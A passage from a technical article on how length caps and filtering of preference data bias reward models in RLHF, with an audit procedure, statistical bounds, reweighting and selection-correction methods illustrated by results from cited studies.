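Accuracy on an ordinary test set would fall by less than 2 percentage points between the first and last columns, although accuracy on conflicting pairs fell by almost 7. Only conflicting pairs show how much weight each quality deserves. If length and thoroughness have a correlation of 0.9 among the pairs left after filtering, the longer answer is less thorough in only about 14% of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that unlimited data would solve the problem in this experiment, because every combination still had some chance of appearing. Unlimited data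 would not solve it under a strict cap.

Their other experiment removed the overlap completely. In HH-RLHF, some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the two groups saw different kinds of prompts. An extended version of the dataset adds synthetic labels for the goal that the original annotators did not judge. They trained on 30,000 pairs and varied how often the prompt matched the goal. They compared a plain model with an "adversarial" one, which has a separate output for each goal and a training penalty for encoding the prompt type. The table shows accuracy on pairs where the prompt and the goal do not match.

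| Training prompts that match the goal | 50% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 60.0% | 56.7% | 55.9% | 54.9% |
| Adversarial model | 63.7% | 61.3% | 58.9% | 53.5% |

The adversarial design helped as long as the training data contained some mismatched pairs. Without any, both models were only slightly better than chance, although they ranked 64% and 68% of matching pairs correctly. Both experiments used small networks on top of fixed Llama-3-8B representations, so the numbers may differ for reward models trained in full.

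Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that developers should plan their data instead of recording whatever comparisons users make. They recommend generating pairs of answers that differ in one chosen feature, asking annotators for their reasons, and concentrating on cases where the model is uncertain. For length, a team could request both short and long answers in every task, so that length no longer identifies the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did not test such a program, which depends on language models that can change one feature without changing the others.

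### A seven-step audit

The audit requires the unfiltered dataset. The label counts below come from standard sample-size formulas, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points (steps 2 and 4) or 5 points (step 6).

| Step | What to compute | Labels needed on long pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Retention rates | Share of pairs kept, by length, task and source model | None |
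| 2. Label test | Survival when the long answer won and when it lost | About 800 |
| 3. Survival model | Predicted chance of survival for each pair | None for the overlap check |
| 4. Longer-answer rule | How often the longer answer won, among kept and removed pairs | About 400 |
| 5. Calibration | Calibration error in each length bin | About 400 per bin |
| 6. Retraining | Results by test length for several caps | About 600 per bin |
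| 7. Matched pairs | Change in score when only length changes | None, but people should check about 50 rewrites |

The team can use one set of labeled long pairs for several steps if it keeps the set out of training. It should draw some of those pairs from the current policy and replace them when the policy changes, because Lamparth and colleagues proved that no fixed test set can certify a correction.

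### Step 1: Retention rates

The retention rate is the number of pairs after filtering divided by the number before, calculated separately for each range of lengths, each task and each language model that wrote answers. In the earlier example, the rates would be 95% for quick questions and 15% for detailed tasks. Similar rates across groups mean that the filter hardly changed the mix. Very different rates show which groups shrank, but not whether the learned reward changed.

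The source model matters because a length cap removes more answers from wordy models, and reward models respond to the writing styles of particular models. Fein and colleagues correlated rewards with how typical each answer was of a given language model. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. An answer's source can also be closely related to whether it was chosen. In the long-form benchmark by Huang and colleagues, many of the chosen answers came from proprietary models, while most rejected ones came from smaller models. A cap that removed one model's answers from such data could remove mostly chosen or mostly rejected answers.

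A team that truncates long answers instead of dropping pairs should count the pairs in which either answer lost tokens, and the pairs in which the two answers became identical.

### Step 2: Survival when the long answer won and when it lost

The test uses pairs in which exactly one answer is over the cap. For example, if the long answer won 600 of these pairs and lost 400, and 240 pairs from each group survived the filter, the survival rates are 40% and 60%. The logarithm of their ratio, log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, is the added term in the retention formula, so the filter has lowered the long answers' rewards by about 0.41 relative to those of the short answers. The standard error is 0.06, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

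The comparison should stay within one task and a narrow range of lengths. Otherwise a change in the mix of tasks can look like label-dependent selection.

A strict cap on both texts passes this test because no pairs survive in either group. A script that checked only the chosen text would keep none of the pairs in which the long answer won and all of the pairs in which it lost.

Skipped comparisons have no labels, so a team would have to pay careful annotators to judge a sample of them. In the earlier example of annotators who give up on long comparisons, the long answer would have won 86% of the skipped comparisons but won only 46% of the completed ones. The new annotators should also judge some completed comparisons, in case their tastes differ from the original group's.

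When survival rates are near one half, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes about 400 pairs that the longer answer won and 400 that it lost. If filtering happened after labeling, these labels already exist.

### Step 3: A model that predicts survival

Train a simple classifier, such as a logistic regression, to predict whether each original pair survived. Its inputs should include the lengths of the prompt and both answers, the task, the source models and the amount of formatting. Then add the label as an input, recorded as whether the longer answer won. If this improves predictions on held-out pairs, survival probably depends on the label even after accounting for the other features. This test extends step 2 to pairs in which both answers are short or both are long.

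The same classifier can show where the training data fails to overlap with the current policy's answers. The team can apply it to pairs of those answers and count the pairs with a predicted survival chance below, say, 1%. The training data has almost nothing comparable to these pairs, so the reward model's scores for them are extrapolations. If the only filter is a strict length cap, the team can identify such pairs from the cap alone. A fitted model is more useful when several filters act together or when annotators skip comparisons.

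A classifier can also smooth its estimates so much that it predicts 5% survival in a region where no pairs survived. Teams should therefore count survivors directly in the regions that matter. If none of 300 original pairs in a region survived, the survival rate there is below 1% with 95% confidence.

### Step 4: How often the longer answer won

Singhal and colleagues computed how often the longer answer won in their datasets. An audit should compute this rate separately for the kept and the removed pairs, both overall and within each task. If the two rates differ only overall, the difference comes from a change in the mix of tasks. A difference within a task means the filter removed comparisons with a different preference for length than the ones it kept.

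About 400 labeled pairs from each of the kept and removed sets are enough to distinguish a rate of 50% from one of 60%. The kept pairs already have labels, so only the removed pairs may need new labels.

The rate does not predict what a model will learn from the data. According to *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard reward model trained on Skywork data had a correlation of 0.53 between reward and length, even though the chosen answers in that data are shorter on average than the rejected ones.

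The team should therefore also test the reward model, reporting its accuracy separately for pairs where the preferred answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter. A single average can hide a gain on one group and a loss on the other. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing corrections for length often improved accuracy when the preferred answer was shorter and reduced it when the preferred answer was longer.

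### Step 5: Calibration by length

Sort the held-out pairs into bins by the length of the longer answer. Within each length bin, group the pairs by the probability that the reward model implies for the higher-scoring answer. The calibration error of a length bin is

Σ (n_g / n) · |observed_g − implied_g|,

where the sum runs over the groups, n_g is the number of pairs in group g, n is the number in the whole length bin, implied_g is the group's average implied probability, and observed_g is how often people preferred the higher-scoring answer.

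In these invented results, a model trained under a cap of 1,024 tokens scores 400 pairs in each length bin.

| Longer answer (tokens) | Pairs | Implied | Observed | Accuracy in bin | Calibration error in bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,024 | 240 | 62% | 60% | 70% | 2 points |
| | 160 | 87% | 85% | | |
| 1,025 to 4,096 | 160 | 65% | 60% | 69% | 9 points |
| | 240 | 87% | 75% | | |
| Over 4,096 | 100 | 65% | 56% | 67% | 19 points |
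| | 300 | 93% | 71% | | |

For the longest answers, the error is 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 22 ≈ 19 percentage points. Accuracy falls by only 3 points between the first and last bins.

A common mistake is to compute the implied probability for the chosen answer instead of the higher-scoring one. The chosen answer wins by definition, so the observed rate would be 100% in every group. *RewardUQ* avoids this by entering each pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels. If the groups are symmetric around 50%, this gives the same result as the formula above.

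*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that a low calibration error is not enough, because a model that always predicts the average rate has an error of zero. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is a useful supplement. If all pairs in a group have the group's average probability, the model in the table scores 0.20 on the shortest pairs and 0.25 on the longest. A model that gives every pair a probability of 50% also scores 0.25, so the table model's probabilities for the longest pairs are no more useful than that.

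Small groups inflate the measured calibration error. If 400 pairs are split into ten groups of 40, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an error of about 5 points. With two groups of 200, the error would be about 2 points. A team with few labels on long pairs should therefore use few groups.

### Step 6: Retraining at several caps

One way to detect selection by length is to train the same reward model under several caps, such as 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, and once without a cap. A lower cap also leaves less data, so each capped model needs a control trained on an equally large random sample of the unfiltered pairs. The next step is to plot accuracy, calibration error and average score against the length of the test answers, with one curve for each cap.

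If each capped model gets worse just beyond its own cap and its control does not, the cap is the likely cause. If all the curves fall at the same length, the long pairs are probably harder to judge or have noisier labels. If the curves coincide, the cap did no measurable harm within the tested lengths. Tang and colleagues similarly plot accuracy by context length, but they do not vary a training cap.

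Classifiers and generative judges need separate tests because Huang and colleagues found that generative judges were more sensitive than classifiers to the length of their training texts. Results from a small model also may not carry over to a large one.

Scoring the same pairs with both models makes the comparison more precise, because the models agree on most pairs. If they disagree on 20% of pairs, detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy takes about 600 labeled pairs in each length bin. The subsets of Long-form RewardBench contain 227 to 458 examples, so an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 4 to 6 points, and these subsets can reveal only large failures. Results also vary by chance between training runs, so each length cap needs several runs.

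### Step 7: Same content, different length

The remaining test changes the length of an answer while keeping its content, as Fein and colleagues did with concise and wordy mathematics solutions. One of the newer reward models they tested, a Llama classifier from the research institute AllenAI, scored the correct solution above an incorrect one 81% of the time when the correct one was concise and 56% when it was wordy. For the older DeBERTa model, the figures were 50% and 84%.

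A language model that lengthens an answer may also correct its spelling or change its tone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. To measure the effect of length on a short answer, they would lengthen it, shorten the result again, and compare the two rewritten versions:

effect of length = average of [r(lengthened) − r(lengthened, then shortened)].

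The method compares an answer rewritten once with the same answer rewritten twice, so incidental changes affect both versions and tend to cancel. In one test, the researchers added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o change whether each review started with one. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review scored −7.6 in its original form, −5.6 after one rewrite and −5.6 after two. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

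Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length in popular reward models than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggests. They conclude that reported length bias may be mostly an artifact of such comparisons. Fein and colleagues' results show that wordiness can still change which answer a reward model prefers, at least in mathematics. The double rewrite also assumes that lengthening and shortening cause the same incidental changes, which is doubtful because shortening can delete facts and lengthening can add invented ones. People should therefore read a sample of the rewrites. If they find no changed content in 50, the true rate of such changes is probably below 6%.

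A preference for length can also be confused with a preference for completeness. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates them with 50 answers expanded without new facts and 25 thorough answers cut to about 40% of their length. A judge that favors only length would pick the longer version in both sets, while a judge that favors completeness would pick the uncut answers but have no reason to prefer the expanded ones. Three of the five judges favored the expanded versions and also usually picked the uncut answers. A Claude model slightly disfavored the expanded versions and picked the uncut answer 96% of the time. With only 25 cut answers, a result of 88% is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 96%.

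A team can detect the effect of a cap by writing each answer at several lengths above and below it, such as 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, and plotting the average score at each length. If the score keeps rising beyond the cap, the policy can gain reward by padding. A gentle fall may be appropriate, since readers dislike padding. With 200 prompts, the estimate of how often the reward model prefers the longer version has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, so this test is one of the cheapest steps in the audit. It doesn't measure whether the reward model can recognize when a long answer contains something worth reading.

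### Bounds without long labels

A team without labels for the removed pairs can still bound the reward model's accuracy on the full dataset. If a filter removed 20% of pairs and the model is right on 75% of the rest, the remaining pairs contribute 0.8 × 75% = 60 percentage points to overall accuracy. The removed pairs contribute between 0 and 20 points, so overall accuracy lies between 60% and 80%. If the filter removed a share m and accuracy on the rest is a, overall accuracy lies between (1 − m)a and (1 − m)a + m. These bounds hold whatever the reason for the removal, even if it depended on the labels.

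Two assumptions can narrow the range, though the data can't confirm either. If the model does at least as well as chance on the removed pairs, the lower bound rises to 70%. If its accuracy on the removed pairs is within 10 points of its accuracy on the kept pairs, the range is 73% to 77%.

The same arithmetic applies to the preference for length. If the longer answer won 55% of the surviving pairs and 20% of all pairs are missing, it would have won between 44% and 64% of all pairs. A reward model should then score the longer answer somewhere between 0.24 lower and 0.58 higher than the shorter one, so we can't tell which of the two it should favor.

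The bounds are least informative when the cap removes most of the pairs, which is also when a team most needs them. In the earlier example of a policy that outgrew its training data, the cap removed 99.7% of the new pairs. If accuracy on the rest were 75%, overall accuracy could be anywhere between 0.2% and 99.9%.

Labeling even a few of the removed pairs helps far more than most assumptions about them. In the example with 20% of pairs removed, suppose a team labels a random sample of 100 removed pairs and the model is right on 65. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on the removed pairs is about 56% to 74%, which puts overall accuracy between 71% and 75%.

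## Reweighting the surviving pairs

If a filter removed most but not all of the long comparisons, a team can give the remaining ones more weight in training. The weights depend on the retention probabilities, which the team can estimate during the audit.

### One over the retention probability

Suppose a filter keeps one long pair in five. Each long pair that remains stands for five original ones, so the team multiplies its loss by 5. In general, a pair with retention probability ρ gets an importance weight of 1/ρ, and the loss becomes

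weighted loss = (1/N) · Σ (1/ρ) · [−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))],

where the sum runs over the surviving pairs and N is the number of pairs before filtering.

If a pair has an ordinary loss of 0.37 and a probability ρ = 0.2 of surviving the filter, it contributes 0.37/0.2 = 1.85 when it survives and nothing when it doesn't. Its average contribution is 0.2 × 1.85 = 0.37, the same as without the filter. If every pair has some chance of surviving, the weighted loss on the survivors therefore equals, on average, the ordinary loss on the full dataset.

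Weights can also correct selection that depends on the label, provided ρ is the probability of keeping the pair given its label. In the earlier example of two equally good answers, the long answer kept 50 of its 100 votes and the short one kept all 100. Giving each of the long answer's remaining votes a weight of 2 restores the tie.

Reweighting works only if the team knows the retention probabilities or can estimate them well, and none of them is zero. A hard cap breaks the second condition because it removes every overlong pair. The remaining pairs all have a weight of 1, so weighted training is identical to ordinary training.

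A team that still controls its filter can avoid this problem by keeping a small random share of the overlong pairs. In the earlier example of a reward that rises and then falls with length, the best straight line has a slope of 0 on the full data and 1.5 under a hard cap of 1,000 tokens. If the filter keeps 5% of the pairs with an answer over 1,000 tokens, the slope is about 0.1 without weights and 0 with them. This 5% has so much influence because the two answers in these pairs differ most in length, and because overlong pairs made up 15 of every 16 pairs before filtering. The weights restore the best straight line for the full data, but that line still doesn't capture the reward's rise and fall.

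Weights are worth considering if the model is too simple or if survival depends on the label. Otherwise they only add noise.

### What the weights cost

Unequal weights make the fit less precise, because a few pairs have a large influence on it. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which is roughly the number of equally weighted pairs that would give the same precision.

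Suppose a dataset has 700 short and 300 long pairs. A filter keeps all the short pairs and 20% of the long ones, leaving 60 long pairs, each with a weight of 5. The weights add up to 700 + 60 × 5 = 1,000, and their squares add up to 700 + 60 × 25 = 2,200. The effective sample size is 1,000²/2,200, or about 455.

| Long pairs kept | Surviving pairs | Weight of a long pair | Effective sample size |
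|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 760 | 5 | 455 |
| 5% | 715 | 20 | 149 |

Keeping 5% of the long pairs instead of 20% removes only 45 more pairs but cuts the effective sample size by two thirds. Individual errors also matter more, because one mislabeled long pair now counts as much as 20 mislabeled short ones. Discarding short pairs to restore the original mix would be even worse, because the team could keep only 35 of them alongside the 15 remaining long pairs, for a total of 50.

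### Clipping and flattening

A team can make the fit more stable by making the weights less extreme, but this leaves some of the selection uncorrected. Clipping replaces every weight above some limit with the limit. Flattening raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the weights unchanged and 0 makes them all equal.

Suppose the team wants to know how often the longer answer wins. It wins in 50% of the short pairs and 70% of the long ones, so the overall rate was 56% before filtering. The filter keeps 5% of the long pairs. In the table, the total error combines the standard error with the bias, the difference between the average estimate and 56%. Both errors are in percentage points.

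| Weight of a long pair | Effective sample size | Average estimate | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (full weight) | 149 | 56.0% | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 10 (clipped) | 328 | 53.5% | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 (clipped) | 559 | 51.9% | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 4.5 (flattened to the power 0.5) | 588 | 51.7% | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| 1 (no correction) | 715 | 50.4% | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Clipping at 10 is slightly better than using the full weights. With ten times as many pairs, however, the total error would fall to 1.2 points for the full weights and only to 2.6 for the clipped ones, because more data doesn't reduce the bias from clipping.

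Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, derived the best compromise for a linear regression on two groups that differ only in their average outcome. If a group makes up a share s of the training data and t of the target population, its best share of the total weight is approximately

(t + ηs) / (1 + η), with η = kσ² / [n · d² · s(1 − s)],

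where n is the number of training examples, k the number of coefficients, σ² the noise variance and d the difference between the groups' averages. For the 715 surviving pairs, s is 2.1% and t is 30%. If σ² and d are both 1 and the model has 10 coefficients, the long pairs should get 19% of the total weight instead of 30%, which means a weight of about 11 each instead of 20. With ten times the data, the best weight rises to about 18.

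The formula is for linear regression, so it is only a guide for reward models. For neural networks, Holstege and colleagues set aside part of the training data, give it the full weights, and search for the training weights that minimize the loss on it. In their tests, which retrained only the last layer of a network, this improved several existing methods, most of all when the dataset or its smallest groups were small. The method does not cover groups absent from the training data.

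In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang and colleagues fit a linear regression at several flattening powers instead of choosing one. They then average the results, using the data to determine how much each fit counts. If the regression is correctly specified, the average relies mostly on the unweighted fit.

### Reweighting toward the current policy

A team can also weight old preference pairs to represent the answers its policy generates now. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this to reduce overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. They attribute the problem to a reward model that is too simple to be right everywhere. It is fitted to the starting policy's answers, and a later policy's answers would need a different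 fit.

If π₁ is the starting policy, which wrote the training answers, and π is the current one, a pair's weight is

w = [π(chosen) / π₁(chosen)] × [π(rejected) / π₁(rejected)],

with all probabilities conditional on the prompt. The annotator's probability of preferring one answer doesn't appear, because it is the same under both policies and cancels.

The procedure repeats these steps:

1. Compute the weights for the current policy and train a reward model on the original pairs with them.
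2. Train the policy on the new rewards, with a penalty for drifting from the policy that started this round.
3. Reset the optimizer and the value network, which predicts rewards during policy training, and start the next round.

Reweighting the surviving pairs needs no new answers or labels. Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much compute, so the researchers retrained it after every 100,000 training samples. Two extra rounds of reward modeling lengthened one run from 549 to 653 minutes.

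They first tested the idea on a small artificial problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with four hidden units. Ordinary training improved the policy and then made it worse. With full, unflattened weights, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds.

For language models, they used a Skywork reward model instead of human judges. It labeled 278,496 pairs of answers and later compared the trained policies' answers with reference answers. The table shows the percentage of these comparisons that the policies won. "Standard RL" is PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, except for the largest Pythia model, where it is GRPO.

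| Task and language model | Starting policy | DPO | Standard RL | Corrected, 2 rounds | Corrected, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
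| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

Three rounds beat standard reinforcement learning in every row, though by only about 3 points in chat. They also did better when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the Skywork model as both annotator and judge, with a win rate of 70.4% compared with 57.0% for PPO.

It is much less clear that the weights caused these gains. For the language models, Ackermann and colleagues capped each ratio at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001, so no pair could have a weight above 10^0.001, or about 1.002. Even a pair that had become e²⁰⁰ times less likely under the new policy would have a weight of about 0.82, so the corrected loss must have been close to the ordinary one.

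They also tested parts of the procedure separately, in single runs on the summarization task.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new drift penalty | 67.5% |
| Full method, 2 rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, 3 rounds | 71.7% |

Changing the drift penalty alone accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The other 4.2 points could come from the weights, from combining the resets with the new penalty, or from switching to a freshly trained reward model with different errors. Separating these explanations would require retraining the reward model with equal weights, which the researchers' comparison doesn't include. Powers from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4% with no clear trend, so the strength of the correction seems to matter little.

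The weights have to be this flat because each answer's probability is a product over its tokens. Suppose the logarithm of each token's probability ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. For two answers of 50 tokens each, the effective sample size is about 37% of the number of pairs. For two answers of 500 tokens each, it is about one in 22,000, so the 278,496 pairs would count as about 13. Ackermann and colleagues also proved that the reward model's excess loss has an upper bound proportional to the largest weight. Full weights are therefore least practical for long answers.

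The method can't repair a hard length cap either. If a filter deletes every long answer, the dataset contains none to reweight, even though the starting policy in theory gives some probability to any answer the current policy writes. The chat experiments don't test this, because the researchers removed long examples from both training and evaluation, leaving answers of at most 106 tokens. The method also requires the starting policy's probability for each answer, which teams often lack for datasets that combine answers from many models.

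### When the weights omit a cause of selection

Reweighting corrects for selection only as far as the estimated retention probabilities capture it. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured how much selection can remain. They studied whether a language model's written reasoning determines its final answer by changing one intermediate value for each arithmetic problem and checking whether the model gave the new correct result. Some published evaluations score only the problems the model originally solved, which is a form of filtering.

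Pan and Pan tested GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems, so they could compare the results with and without the filter. The model responded correctly to the change in 50.7% of all problems and in 58.1% of the 515 it had originally solved. The filtered average minus the full average equals the covariance between outcome and survival, divided by the survival rate. Here that is 0.038/0.515, or 7.4 percentage points.

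They then weighted each solved problem by one over its probability of being solved, which they estimated from the number of steps that could be changed.

| Estimate | Correct responses to the change | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Solved problems, unweighted | 58.1% | 0% |
| Weights from a logistic regression | 56.4% | 23% |
| Weights from the survival rate at each number of steps | 55.5% | 34% |
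| All problems | 50.7% | 100% |

The logistic weights reduced precision only slightly. The largest weight was 3.83, and the effective sample size was 472 out of 515. But solved problems differed from unsolved ones even when they had the same number of steps. Among problems with eight steps, for example, the model responded correctly in 50% of those it had solved and 41.5% of the whole group. Increasing the weight of the solved problems can't remove that difference.

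If annotators skip difficult comparisons, weights based on length would not correct the resulting bias, because the completed comparisons would still be easier than average after weighting. A high effective sample size would not rule out this bias.

### Why weights can fade in large networks

Even correct weights can be ineffective in a large network. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), by Byrd and Lipton, tested weight ratios from 1:256 to 256:1 between classes. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most of the weighted networks behaved like unweighted ones.

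The effect of reweighting fades during training if the network can rank every training pair correctly, because training can then keep lowering the loss by widening all the reward gaps between chosen and rejected answers. For a pair with a large gap z in favor of the chosen answer, the loss is close to e^(−z). A weight of 20 multiplies this loss by 20, which has the same effect as reducing the gap by log 20, or about 3. That matters when gaps are around 2, but hardly at all when they are around 100. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account of how the effect fades.

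When a model can't fit every pair, the weights continue to influence which ones it gets wrong. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) compares two models on two curved, interlocking groups of points. The final boundary from logistic regression depended on the weights, but a small neural network separated the groups completely whatever the weights were. In a larger network that classified photos of cats and dogs, the effect of the weights disappeared after about 230 passes through the training data.

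Byrd and Lipton partly restored the effect of the weights with L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters and so limits how far the gaps can grow. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not help. Vo found the same in the cat and dog experiment. With L2 regularization, however, the strength of the correction depends on the regularization setting as well as the weights. Another option is to stop training early, while the weights still matter. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models this phase. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier work that restored the effect by changing the loss function.

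Reward models may be less affected than these image classifiers. Developers often train them for only one or two passes, which leaves little time to memorize the labels, and people disagree about many pairs. Driss and colleagues also report that learned weights were effective for reward models trained on human preferences. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how extra weight on each Skywork pair would change the loss on different parts of RM-Bench, computes one weight per pair to reduce the model's reliance on superficial cues, and retrains the model with those weights. Both methods choose weights for their effect on the model, not to represent pairs that a filter removed. A team that uses retention weights can check whether the weights have any effect by training a second model without them and comparing the two on long pairs.

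### Subtracting a known offset

For label-dependent selection, a team can correct the reward gap directly and leave every pair with a weight of 1. In the retention formula, the surviving votes follow the true gap plus log(ρA/ρB). The team adds this known term to the gap during training:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + log(ρ₁/ρ₂)).

Here ρ₁ is the probability of keeping the pair given the recorded outcome, and ρ₂ is the probability of keeping it if the other answer had won. The team scores answers using *r* without the added term.

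In the example where filtering leaves 50 votes for the long answer and 100 for the short one, the added term for the long answer is log(0.5/1) = −0.69. The votes imply that the reward gap plus this term is log(50/100) = −0.69, so the reward gap is 0, as it should be for equally good answers.

Statisticians call this a truncated-sample likelihood, because it uses the probability of the recorded outcome given that the comparison survived.

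Weights and offsets give the same answer for a correctly specified model with enough data, but they can differ if the model is too simple. In Fithian and Hastie's oatmeal example, weighting the sample would restore the whole population's coefficient of 1.4, while subtracting the offset would correct only the intercept and leave the coefficient at −0.83. If the team trusts the model, the offset is the better choice because it avoids extreme weights. Its effect can still fade, as the effect of weights can, if a network fits every pair, because adding a constant to the gap has nearly the same effect as changing the pair's weight.

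In linear regression, researchers can now correct for some kinds of selection without knowing the filter in advance. *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (Kouridakis, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for data in which an example appears only if its outcome falls within certain ranges. For example, a classic study of earnings included only people below an income limit. The algorithm estimates the ranges from the surviving examples, then fits the regression with a likelihood that accounts for the missing outcomes. It works only if a reasonable share of examples survive and they vary enough to estimate every coefficient.

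Like the method of Daskalakis and colleagues, this one doesn't work for binary preference labels. It might be easier to adapt if annotators also rated how much better the chosen answer was, since a filter on those ratings could leave a visible gap in their distribution.

### Modeling survival and preference together

If the team doesn't know how survival depends on preference, it can try to estimate survival and preference together. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, do this with ImplicitRM, a method that learns from actions such as copying an answer. Users copy an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act, so an uncopied answer may still be good.

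ImplicitRM estimates the probability p that a user likes an answer and the probability t that the user would act on that preference. It then divides the uncopied answers into three groups. If p is 0.6 and t is 0.3, the probability of no copy is 1 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.82, which gives these shares:

| User's opinion | Would the user act? | Share of uncopied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the answer | No | 0.6 × 0.7 / 0.82 = 51% |
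| Dislikes the answer | Yes | 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.82 = 15% |
| Dislikes the answer | No | 0.4 × 0.7 / 0.82 = 34% |

The uncopied answer therefore counts as 51% liked and 49% disliked in the loss for p. Training alternates between computing these shares and updating the two estimates.

Wang and colleagues simulated such feedback from three datasets with known ratings, so that the chance of an action depended on the true preference. They compared methods by R², the share of the variation in true preferences that the predictions explain.

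| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse-probability weights | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| ImplicitRM with t held fixed | 0.219 | 0.395 | 0.646 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Weighting alone did worse than no correction on HelpSteer and barely helped on UltraFeedback, because it still treated uncopied answers as disliked. ImplicitRM did best on all three datasets, and a substantial part of its advantage came from letting t vary between answers.

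The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that the estimated shares are correct, which the data can't guarantee. The copy rate gives only the product of p and t. A rate of 18% fits an answer that 60% of users like and 30% would act on, but it also fits one that 30% like and 60% would act on. The method therefore depends on its starting point and on how the networks generalize, and simulated feedback may be easier to separate into p and t than real behavior. Skipped comparisons are less ambiguous than uncopied answers because a team that logs them knows which verdicts are missing, though not what those verdicts would have been.

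Heckman's two-step correction, the standard approach in economics, addresses this with an extra variable that affects selection but not the outcome. In the earlier example of women's wages, that variable can be whether a woman has children.

The first step uses the whole sample, including women without a recorded wage, to estimate each woman's probability of working. It uses a probit model, which resembles logistic regression but is based on the normal distribution. For each working woman, the researcher then computes the inverse Mills ratio,

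λ = φ(z) / Φ(z),

where Φ(z) is her estimated probability of working, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. The ratio is 0.20 for a probability of 90%, 0.80 for 50% and 1.75 for 10%, so it is largest for women who work despite a low estimated chance of doing so.

The second step is an ordinary regression of wages among the working women, with λ as an additional variable. Including λ accounts for the bias that selection would otherwise add to the estimated effects of the other variables. Without a variable like children, λ depends only on variables already in the regression and is nearly linear over much of its range. The regression then can't separate the effect of selection from the ordinary effects of those variables unless the normality assumption is exactly right.

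A team that collects preferences can create such a variable by offering a random half of its annotators a bonus for finishing long comparisons. The bonus should affect whether they finish, but not which answer they prefer. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 people would prefer the long answer, but only 65 finish, and the long answer gets 46% of their votes. If 90 finish with the bonus, including 52 of the 60 who would prefer the long answer, its share rises to 58%. Extending a straight line through these two results to the point where everyone finishes gives 62%, close to the true 60%.

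Heckman's second step assumes a continuous outcome such as a wage, so a team would need a version for two-valued labels. The usual one fits two probit models together, one for whether the comparison is finished and one for which answer is preferred, and estimates the correlation between their errors. This makes the preference model Thurstone's instead of Bradley and Terry's. The team should also define the outcome as a win for the longer answer, so that the correction changes sign when the two answers swap places.

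## Adding long comparisons and removing length from the reward

If a filter removed every long pair, reweighting the remaining pairs cannot restore the missing comparisons. A team can instead add long comparisons to the data, or change the reward so that it depends less on length. Most published methods of either kind try to reduce length bias in datasets of fairly short answers. A method can succeed at that and still give the reward model no information about how people judge long answers.

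### A higher cap and balanced sampling

Raising the length cap is the most direct remedy. If annotators have already judged the overlong pairs, this requires only more memory and computing time. If a generation cap cut the original answers short, or if someone filtered the dataset before publishing it, the team needs new answers and new labels. Even a small share of long pairs helps, because the team can then give them more weight to correct for their scarcity.

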